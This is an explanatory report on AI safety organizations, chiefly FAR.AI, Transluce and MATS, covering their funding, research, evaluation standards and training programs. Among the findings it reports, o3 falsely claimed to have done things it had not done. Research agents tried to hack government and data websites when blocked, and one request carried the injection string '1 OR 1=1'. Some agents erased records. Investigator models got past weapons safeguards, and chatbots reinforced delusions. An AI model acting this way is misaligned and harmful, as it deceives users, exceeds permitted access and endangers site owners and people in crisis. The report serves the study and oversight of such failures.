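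Some of this work directly supports people who stay at universities. FAR.AI makes grants to academics as well as independent researchers, and in September 2026 it planned a workshop for researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities. The number of participants who later took up safety research would be a better measure of success than attendance figures.

In March 2023, FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley. By the end of that year it had about 40 members, including people from MATS and the research group AI Impacts. Young organizations can rent desks there and get meals, meeting rooms and a weekly seminar.

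The International Dialogues on AI Safety had a more political purpose. They brought together senior scientists from China and the West, whose governments were unlikely to discuss the subject so freely. Russell, Yoshua Bengio, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. FAR.AI organized it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, so Gleave was again working with his former adviser's center.

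At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI development. These include systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Venice that September, they called for international emergency planning and said developers should have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross such lines.

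According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in forming policy. He was one of the original conveners, so he has reason to view the statements favorably, and he gave no example of a rule that had changed. The statements may still be useful because they show that prominent scientists on both sides can describe the dangers in the same terms.

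Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the first meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum to run the dialogues. The forum started in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor. It obtained charity status and began to separate in late 2024, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the separation was complete.

Yawen Duan, who co-wrote the KataGo paper, is now a senior researcher at the forum, according to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*. The forum's projects include developing ways for countries to report AI incidents to one another and manage a crisis together. The forum spun out of FAR.AI, which was itself a spinout, and it grew out of FAR.AI's events more than anything Gleave had studied at Berkeley.

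### Research and adoption

In 2026 FAR.AI began to describe itself as a nonprofit for AI security "research and adoption", though its home page still used the phrase "research & education" in November. The new wording reflects a complaint that safety methods often stay in research papers and never reach the models people use. *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* sets out how the organization hopes to change this:

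1. Its own researchers develop a new method.
2. Workshops and grants encourage other researchers to work on the same problem.
3. FAR.AI tests the best ideas on models close in size to the leading ones.
4. It helps companies and governments use them, partly by testing new models before release.
5. It publishes safety rankings, so that companies have a reason to improve.

Most university groups stop after the first two steps. They rarely have enough computing power for the third, and professors get little credit for the fourth. FAR.AI is now large enough to attempt all five, and it plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 during 2026.

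The plan also has FAR.AI advising AI companies while publicly judging them. It might hesitate to embarrass a company that gives it early access to models. Its 10% cap on revenue from AI developers limits the financial pressure, but it could still lose that access. So far, FAR.AI has published bad results for products from large companies, including Google.

There is little public evidence yet that the approach works. FAR.AI claimed in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its research had influenced safety practices at major AI labs, but gave no examples. The best-documented case of adoption is still KataGo. Wu added FAR.AI's attacks to the program's training in 2022 and again in 2024, and FAR.AI beat it again both times.

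## Transluce: a nonprofit lab run by a Berkeley professor

Unlike Adam Gleave, Jacob Steinhardt was already a Berkeley professor when he co-founded his organization. The Hertz Foundation calls him an associate professor, as did SCAI in April 2025, but MATS, where he is a mentor, and Schmidt Sciences, in *Community Perspective*, call him an assistant professor. The last two profiles are probably out of date, since assistant professor is the junior rank.

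None of these profiles mentions a leave from Berkeley. LawZero describes him as running a research group there, so he presumably still supervises students, but it's unclear whether he accepts new ones. He is an author of two long investigations that Transluce published in September 2026. Both list Transluce as his only affiliation, and none of his co-authors lists Berkeley. This suggests that he does much of his newest research outside the university, though two publications are thin evidence.

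### The founders' plan

Sarah Schwettmann, the other founder and Transluce's chief scientist, had already worked on a similar idea at MIT. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, she and Tamar Rott Shaham led the work on MAIA, an AI agent that studies the neurons of another model. A neuron is a small unit of a neural network that produces a number, its activation, in response to the input. MAIA creates images, checks how strongly they activate a neuron, and uses the results to plan its next experiment. Human researchers work in much the same way but can't study every neuron in a large model.

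In their October 2024 letter, the founders named this problem of scale as one of Transluce's two main concerns. People can't read all of a model's activations or try every possible prompt, so the founders wanted to train AI systems to search through them and explain the results. The other concern was openness. They planned to publish their tools, test them on models that anyone can download, and work with AI companies and governments once outsiders had checked the methods.

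A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that developers would train their models to pass any test Transluce published. If Transluce ran the tests itself, it would at least know how many attempts a company had made. The objection seems right for fixed tests. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* now allows it to keep some attack prompts private, so it can check whether a developer has fixed the wider problem or only the published examples.

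### Describing what neurons respond to

One of Transluce's first releases was a set of descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to the code, divides the process into three steps:

1. The software collects exemplars, which are passages of text that activate the neuron strongly.
2. An explainer model reads them and writes a short description, such as "references to the 1980s".
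3. The software scores the description. The usual method is to have another model predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, then compare them with the real ones.

OpenAI had earlier used GPT-4 to write and score such descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Transluce trained a much smaller explainer to make the process cheaper. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that the explainer's descriptions matched a human expert's on automated measures.

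People can use the descriptions to look for the cause of a mistake. One early user asked Llama how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. Transluce's interface showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is only one question, though, and suppressing neurons can change an answer for reasons unrelated to their descriptions.

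A description can also accurately summarize the text that activates a neuron but miss what matters, the neuron's effect on the model's answer. A score based on predicting activations won't reveal this. According to Bau Lab, the scores of OpenAI's original method fell sharply on larger models. Describing neurons this way also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders normally don't have for GPT or Claude.

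Transluce has since trained models to directly answer questions about another model's activations. Transluce's *Research* lists an August 2026 report on extending this approach to models with a trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the Llama model.

### Searching for rare behavior

An investigator agent takes a description of a behavior, such as recommending self-harm, and looks for prompts that make a target model behave that way. Transluce trains the agent by trial and error, rewarding it when a prompt gets an answer that fits the description.

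Rare behavior makes this hard, because almost every attempt earns nothing and the agent has no idea which prompts were closer. Transluce's solution is a propensity bound, or PRBO. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a jobs page that reprints Transluce's summary, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a stated criterion. A standard inequality from statistics gives a simple bound of this kind:

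log *p* ≥ Σ *q*(*y*) × log(*M*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*))

Here *p* is the chance that the target shows the behavior in response to a prompt, and each *y* is an answer that shows it. *M*(*y*) is the probability that the target gives answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) is how often a helper model suggests that answer.

Suppose there are two harmful answers and the target gives each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A thousand ordinary attempts would miss both about 82% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. If the helper suggests each answer half the time, the bound is 2 in 10,000, which is the true probability of a harmful answer. If the helper only ever suggests one of them, the bound is 1 in 10,000, which is too low but still much more useful than zero. The agent can use the bound to tell whether a new prompt makes harmful answers more likely, even if it has never seen the target give one.

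With this method, Transluce found that some downloadable models would recommend self-harm to users, according to its fundraising appeal from around the end of 2025. Its small investigator models also found ways past the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in every leading system Transluce tested.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. A low bound may only mean that the helper missed the most likely harmful answers. The agent also searches only for behavior that someone thought to describe. The calculation above requires the target's probabilities, which companies often keep private. The automated judge, like KataGo, may have blind spots that the agent learns to exploit.

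Before OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, Transluce tested it and found that, even with ordinary prompts, it persistently claimed to have done things it had not done.

### Docent

AI agents produce more text than people can comfortably check. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, the record of a single task, called a transcript, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Docent is Transluce's tool for searching these transcripts.

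A user gives Docent a set of transcripts and a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. An AI reader checks each transcript separately and records what it finds. A second step sorts the findings into groups, perhaps by the cause of the mistake. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes this as a common use of the tool.

In February 2026 Transluce used Docent to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The newer model was 6.5 percentage points behind on the official leaderboard and 11.4 points behind when Transluce repeated the test. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports that Docent found a probable cause in under an hour. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, and the instructions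 didn't mention a time limit.

On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points. This is good evidence that timeouts caused much of the gap, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.1 Codex is the better model, because leaving out the timeouts probably leaves out the longest tasks. Repeating the benchmark with more time would be a more direct test.

AI readers can miss or misread things, so users still need to check important findings against the transcripts. More than 25 organizations, including Google DeepMind and METR, had used Docent by the time of the fundraising appeal. Anthropic used it to study Claude 4 before release.

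Docent also helps developers build better agents. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* advertises it for improving agents' instructions and comparing versions of a model during training. People who think the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks speed up AI could reasonably say the same of Docent. That risk seems worth taking if Docent also helps developers notice cheating, but Transluce has not published a way to compare the two effects.

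### Testing chatbots on mental health

Transluce's largest evaluation of 2026 tested how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges graded the answers for 14 kinds of behavior, which more than 30 clinical experts helped define. Only half of the 14 have well-understood effects on people in crisis.

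OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the invented users more realistic. According to Fried and Mills's *AI safety gaps* (2026), the two companies scanned a week of real chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never encouraged suicide, but many would still help write a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, sometimes while urging the user to seek help. Schwettmann told Axios that models were poor at detecting the danger behind such requests.

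These percentages aren't rates among real users, because Transluce deliberately included many difficult cases. It also had to test the older models through the developer interface, since the companies had removed them from their consumer apps. Those apps may have had extra safeguards, so the actual improvement could be somewhat smaller than measured. Transluce published the transcripts and judging results, so other researchers can check the grading.

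### Tracing agents on the open internet

In September 2026 Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). AI agents had been using urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses, to reach sites they could not open directly. The service kept public records of these scans, which Cable, Chiu and colleagues used to reconstruct what the agents had done.

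The clearest activity began on 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a direct request failed, it tried a tool that converts web pages to plain text, then put a small program inside a web address. In May and June, agents tried to hack three sources of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They seem to have turned to hacking when simpler methods failed during ordinary research tasks.

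Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. They found no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but warned that the public records were incomplete. The warning was justified, since at about the same time Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public government information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*).

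A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. One request contained the text "1 OR 1=1". Because 1 always equals 1, a badly protected database may respond by returning every record. The attempt failed, and the department reported no effect on its services.

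The agents were probably taking a test. Nearly all of a group of more than 10,000 requests matched one question about school counselors and racial bullying in four states, from Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark. Those requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI. Agents also sent 899 requests to Canada's national archives, 13 of which contained attacks, but the evidence there was weaker, and Cable and colleagues declined to attribute these requests confidently to OpenAI.

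Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity company, then spent 48 hours examining the public evidence. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) found that agents had entered staging environments, the private copies of websites that developers use for testing. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the full extent of the access may never be public. Transluce had released its data and invited others to look further, and volunteers have since posted their own investigations on its site. One post describes models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI trying to get around website restrictions, so the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI.

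### Standards for outside evaluators

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations, including METR, that test AI systems or study how to test them. Its members complain that companies often give outside evaluators too little access, information and time, a problem Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. This can lead to poor tests that make a model look safer than it is.

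The forum published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence, and includes a checklist. Evaluators must publish a policy on conflicts of interest and another on how they disclose the flaws they find. Under its disclosure policy, Transluce generally gives a developer up to 60 days to fix a security vulnerability before making it public. For problems such as flattery or deception, which rarely have a quick fix, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer first.

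In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies promised access like that of an employee. The forum responded on 18 September with a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions:

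- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the access they received.

More than 200 people have signed the letter, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

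Transluce soon had a chance to try this itself. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from 13 November, describes a six-week project beginning in early December. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the tests the company uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw reasoning.

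OpenAI keeps a lot of control. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although those may be the ones the public knows least about. Transluce acknowledges that its access is well short of an employee's.

The agreement has some useful protections. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers should be able to tell if OpenAI removed something important, though they may not learn what it was.

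### Donations from employees of AI companies

Transluce received over a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of two companies it evaluates. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves paid nothing, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026.

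FAR.AI's 10% cap excludes employees' donations, so Transluce's 2025 figure would be zero if counted the same way. Transluce discloses its funding more honestly than FAR.AI, but it sets no cap and may later accept payment from developers. When it made its appeal, Transluce was trying to raise $11 million and got about 20% of its funding from customers, so losing the Anthropic donors would be a serious problem.

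Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticized the forum, thinks such arrangements give only an appearance of independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this argument about a whole network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. One example is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust environmental inspectors with similar ties to BP and Shell.

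A second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies gaps in AEF-1. Transluce's own rules close some of them only partly:

| Possible influence | Transluce's safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who work for a developer | Publishes their share of revenue and discloses relevant funding with its results | No limit on the share |
| Donors with other ties to a developer | Accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control | Former employees and outside investors don't count in the published share |
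| Evaluators with shares in a developer | Removes anyone with a significant financial interest, including through a spouse or dependent | No automatic rule for siblings or friends |
| Evaluators who have worked for a developer or hope to | Staff must report potential conflicts | No automatic rule for recent jobs or pending offers |
| Fear of losing access | Will report what OpenAI refused during the pilot | Companies still decide whom to invite back |

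Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. An Anthropic employee who resigned in December and donated shares in January would not be included in the 32%, even though their interest in Anthropic's success had not changed. Transluce could easily improve the published figure by adding former employees and major investors.

Transluce's published findings show no obvious favoritism. It has criticized OpenAI repeatedly, and it found Claude Opus 4 among the worst models for reinforcing delusions. Its most damaging investigations concerned OpenAI, the main competitor of the company whose employees give the most, which could raise suspicion. But the public records led to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has accepted responsibility for at least some of them. Influence over which questions Transluce never investigates would be much harder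 to detect.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for evaluators, starting with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company or its employees. But the money would still come from the industry, and if contributions were voluntary, companies that disliked the results could stop paying.

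## The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the MATS program

MATS, which now takes on more than a hundred AI safety researchers at a time, grew out of an undergraduate course that covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Stephen Luby had the idea for the course and emailed Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if he wanted to teach it. Veit reported that Edwards, who was about to move from Michigan to Stanford, immediately said yes. By spring 2020, its second year, the course had about 100 students.

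Stanford's effective altruism group and Open Philanthropy both contacted Luby about the course, and those conversations led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Its first summer program, funded by Open Philanthropy, offered undergraduates $7,500 each for 10 to 20 research projects. Applicants had to find their own mentor and write a proposal. SERI received scores of proposals, mostly about climate change.

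In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.5 million over two years for SERI's fellowships, research, career advice, speaker series and faculty support. According to the EA Forum, SERI had also received $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022. Roughly nine-tenths of this money therefore came from Open Philanthropy.

AI gradually took up more of the initiative's time. SERI had a reading group on AI safety, and one summer fellow forecast how quickly AI might take off, according to Founders Pledge. Stuart Russell took part in SERI's first conference, in April 2021. Founders Pledge warned that SERI's effect would be slow and hard to measure, because an undergraduate who becomes interested in existential risks may not act on them for years.

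### The trial of 2021

The ML Alignment Theory Scholars program was meant for people who could start much sooner. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop organized its trial in the autumn of 2021 and signed SERI's announcement of it with Evan Hubinger, the mentor. "Alignment theory" meant reasoning about the problem from first principles, without running experiments.

The organizers asked the discussion leaders of an online AI safety course run from Cambridge, England, to suggest promising participants. They interviewed the candidates and paid the ones they chose for six weeks of part-time work. Each participant worked through Hubinger's reading list, then took an existing post about alignment and wrote a clearer, fuller version. Hubinger used the results to decide who could go on to two months of original research, and five people did, including Ryan Kidd.

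Oliver Zhang also co-founded the Center for AI Safety. Kidd confirmed this in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he credited Zhang and Warlop with starting MATS. He told another podcast, Into AI Safety, that Zhang had left to found the center with Dan Hendrycks and was still its chief operating officer. Zhang's name is on the April 2022 call for MATS's second cohort, so he probably left that spring or summer. Warlop stayed for one more cohort.

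MATS names Kidd and Christian Smith as its co-founders. Kidd also calls himself a co-founder in his EA Forum profile, which lists him as chief executive since 2026. In the January interview, though, he said that he "didn't co-found MATS" and took credit for making it bigger and for driving its strategy since about mid-2022. These descriptions can both be right, because Zhang and Warlop started the program at Stanford, and Kidd and Smith later set up the charity that runs it.

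### Leaving Stanford

The program moved to Berkeley for its second cohort. Kidd had visited the organizers there during the trial and told them how he would have run it, and they invited him to help with the next cohort. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) offered applicants a summer in Berkeley and a choice of six mentors. "Ozhang" is Zhang's username.

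The money never had to pass through Stanford. Open Philanthropy paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which acted as MATS's fiscal sponsor.

| Cohort | Research places | Open Philanthropy grants through BERI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 | 5 | $195,000 |
| Summer 2022 | 30 | $1,008,127 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 60 | $2,047,268 |
| Summer 2023 | – | $428,942 |

The grants for the second and third cohorts both work out at about $34,000 a place, so the program grew without becoming more expensive per person. The drop in 2023 is misleading, because Open Philanthropy made a separate grant for that cohort to another charity, AI Safety Support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, it also gave Conjecture, an AI company in London, $457,380 and then $245,000 for MATS's work there.

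Kidd calls 2022 a "summer of love", when everybody's project got funding. MATS took no money from FTX, and he thinks it is one of the few training projects from that summer to survive. Avoiding FTX must have helped, but having Open Philanthropy as a donor probably mattered more.

The program kept the Stanford name after its connection with Stanford ended. The third cohort's call for applicants, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, still used it, although the mentors included Hendrycks and Andrew Critch, who both have Berkeley doctorates. A job advertisement from May 2023 also used "SERI MATS". By the fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, the program had shortened its name to MATS.

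BERI's sponsorship ended at about the same time. MATS's *Financial Transparency* dates the change to the beginning of 2024, and Kidd says MATS had become too big for its sponsor. The new charity, MATS Research, received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, of which about $20 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Leaving Stanford and BERI gave MATS control over its own staff and accounts, but it depends on its main donor at least as heavily as SERI did.

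Stanford supplied the first organizers and a respectable name, which would have helped a tiny program ask strangers for money and time, but it supplied little else. The participants came through the Cambridge course, Hubinger worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy funded the program. Stanford probably stopped mattering in the summer of 2022, when Zhang left and the program moved to where its mentors were.

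SERI went back to studying all the major risks together. It has held a conference or symposium every year since 2023, and the 2025 symposium covered AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* still lists SERI as a partner. SERI's undergraduate research seems to have shrunk. Its website features summer projects only from 2020 and 2021, though SERI also advertised a fellowship in 2022. Stanford undergraduates who want to do AI safety research can now apply to MATS, a much larger program in Berkeley, but they compete with applicants from around the world.

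### Getting in

MATS now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security", and it calls its participants fellows instead of scholars. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data.

1. A language model screened the first applications and removed people who clearly fell short.
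2. It then graded the remaining applicants, and the best 600 or so went through.
3. These applicants chose particular mentors, who reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waiting list.

About 5% of the original applicants therefore got an offer, or one in five of those who reached the mentors. For experimental research, the grade in the second step was:

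Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1 for experience that directly matches the research an applicant wants to do, 0.85 for closely related experience and 0.60 for distantly related experience. Technical skills are weighted 50% for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics.

Suppose two applicants both get 7 out of 10 for technical skills and 6 for soft skills. The first gets 8 for research skills, but in a distant field, and scores 2.4 + 2.45 + 0.9 = 5.75. The second gets only 6 for research skills, but in directly relevant work, and scores 3 + 2.45 + 0.9 = 6.35, so the weaker researcher ranks higher. That may be reasonable for a three-month program, which leaves little time to learn a new field, but it favors people who are already in AI safety.

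Mentors can also set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend 10 hours on a small research project and present what they find. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann mentor fellows at Transluce and offer more than two hours of individual meetings a week. They want strong software engineers or researchers and treat machine learning experience as a bonus, according to MATS's *Transluce*.

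Mentor selection is nearly as competitive. Kidd told Into AI Safety that 275 people had applied to mentor in a single summer and that MATS had turned down about 80% of them. Thirty advisers reviewed the applications. MATS took everyone in roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. Among the rest, staff considered fellows' ratings of returning mentors and chose new mentors partly to cover a wide range of research.

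Kidd modeled this system on Open Philanthropy's. He worked out how its staff made funding decisions, then recruited the kind of experts they consulted. The interviewer called this a possible red flag. Kidd replied that Open Philanthropy now trusts MATS's process and doesn't direct its choices, and that some other donors are pickier about research topics. This is a fair answer about interference, but if the funder and the program consult similar experts, a research idea those experts dislike will have trouble getting support from either. MATS tries to reduce the problem by reserving some places for long shots.

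### Twelve weeks and an extension

Fellows normally spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, working on a project under their mentor. A research manager from MATS helps them plan the project and deal with obstacles. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows get $1,250 a week, computing worth up to $2,000 a week, and lunch and dinner. MATS houses the Berkeley fellows and gives those in London a housing allowance. For the winter cohort starting in January 2027, it has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget for technical research to as much as $16,000 a month.

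In January 2026 each fellow had a computing budget of $12,000 for the whole program, though Kidd said that most spent far less. Fellows had to show that a project needed the money. They are not MATS employees, which makes it easier to take on people who already have a job or a university place to return to.

At the end of the program, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS accepts more than 80% of them. Many of the program's papers come from this extension. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes fellows working at the London Initiative for Safe AI or at FAR.Labs, FAR.AI's office in Berkeley, where they could attend talks and meet possible employers.

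MATS has also begun running three cohorts a year instead of two. Its first autumn cohort was shorter, at ten weeks, and finished on 4 December 2026. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations. By September 2026, 631 people had taken part in MATS since the trial, up from 446 at the start of the year.

### Where alumni go

The most detailed public evidence comes from a survey of people in the first four cohorts. MATS sent it out in the first half of 2024, and 72 people replied, which was 46% of those eligible. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil and colleagues, 2024) reports the following results:

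- 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.
- 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.
- 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

The first two percentages add up to 78% of respondents, or 56 of about 157 alumni. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were working on alignment, the share for all alumni would be 36%. If all of them were, it would be 90%. The real figure is probably well above the middle of that range, but people with a success to report are more likely to respond.

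Independent research also isn't quite the same as a job. Kidd says some alumni live on grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient Giving pays for most of MATS as well, so the number of alumni in AI safety depends partly on how many it chooses to support.

Only one respondent reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work to make AI more powerful. By September 2024, three alumni of these cohorts had reported doing so. Two of them described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. These cases are few, but they show that training in AI safety can also lead to jobs building AI systems.

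MATS published no figure for the share of alumni who went back to a doctorate. One respondent was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, and another had returned to Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis. A third planned to pause a doctorate to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Johannes Treutlein did MATS in 2022, started a doctorate at Russell's center in Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Some people clearly enter or return to universities after MATS while others leave them, but these examples can't show which is more common.

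More recent figures are simpler but harder to check, because MATS gives no response rates for them. *Apply to MATS 9.0* said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. By September 2026, MATS was reporting 75% for all alumni. The difference may only mean that the newest fellows are still looking for work.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. According to MATS's selection analysis, the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, so its results should be treated as an upper limit. The employment figures also look unreliable. In one group, all four respondents count as working at both an AI safety organization and a frontier lab. Those categories may overlap, since the labs have safety teams. But elsewhere the analysis gives the share working at safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, while its table has no cohort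 below 83%.

### Organizations that alumni founded

About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organization or research team. *Applying to MATS* counts more than 30 of these, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Timaeus, which studies how a model's abilities develop during training. Others, such as Atla AI and Theorem Labs, are companies. An earlier announcement gave the same 10% figure for active start-ups alone, so the definition has since broadened.

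Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust one another. During the program they could watch each other's research for months without committing to anything. MATS quotes him in its advertising, so he is not a neutral source, but his explanation is specific and plausible.

The founders of Timaeus said in the 2024 survey that something like their research would probably have happened without MATS, but more than a year later. Cadenza Labs' founder said that the organization probably wouldn't have existed without the program.

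Most of these founders had no connection with Stanford, so they are better evidence of MATS's effect than of any loss to Stanford. Hobbhahn did a doctorate in machine learning before founding Apollo in London. Timaeus grew out of two conferences that its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, helped organize after becoming interested in the subject at MATS.

### Training or selection

The 75% doesn't show how much MATS helped its alumni. The program accepts one applicant in twenty, so its alumni would be impressive even if it taught them nothing. "We're picking the best people", Kidd told Into AI Safety. He explained that MATS selects people who will soon be able to lead research and train others, rather than those it could improve most. That may be a good way to build a field, but it makes the program's own effect very hard to measure.

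Some alumni were already heading for AI safety. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of fellows said they might have done independent alignment research with no mentor if they hadn't joined MATS. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. But MATS may have changed the career direction of the 21% of winter fellows who might otherwise have worked at a technology company on something unrelated to alignment.

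Alumni gave favorable but vague estimates of the program's effect. In 2024, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. A few thought it had done some harm. One had annoyed a doctoral supervisor by leaving temporarily to do unrelated work, and another left feeling out of place in AI safety and less interested in it.

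Among alumni who responded in 2025, 32 said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. New skills add something to the field, but a better résumé may only help a fellow get a job that somebody equally good would otherwise have taken.

That objection would be serious if the number of jobs were fixed, but Kidd says it isn't, because employers have money and struggle to find people who are good enough. He also estimates that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. Employers could still face a shortage if they need experienced researchers and most applicants are beginners. In that case, MATS helps most when it turns beginners into people who can supervise others, and much less when it gives an already capable researcher a famous name to put on an application.

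Hobbhahn's career shows why one percentage can't answer the question. Kidd includes him among the prodigies for whom MATS's "main job is just to get out of their way". If Kidd is right, MATS probably didn't make Hobbhahn a researcher, but he may well have found his co-founders through it. Some organizations seem to exist because of MATS, and it seems to have advanced many careers by months. It is still unknown how many people it brought into AI safety who would never have come otherwise.

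Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a much better answer, but neither alumni survey included such applicants. MATS has the records to make this comparison. According to the selection analysis, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows in three cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test helped applicants get in but had practically no relation to those ratings. These relationships were weak partly because the fellows had already passed a demanding selection, so their scores were fairly similar. But the weak relationships also suggest that many applicants just below the cutoff were about as promising as those just above it.

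The 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026, excluding any who later got a place, would be a natural group to compare with the fellows. If 50% of them work in AI safety in two years, compared with 75% of the fellows, then about one fellow in four would be working in the field because of MATS.

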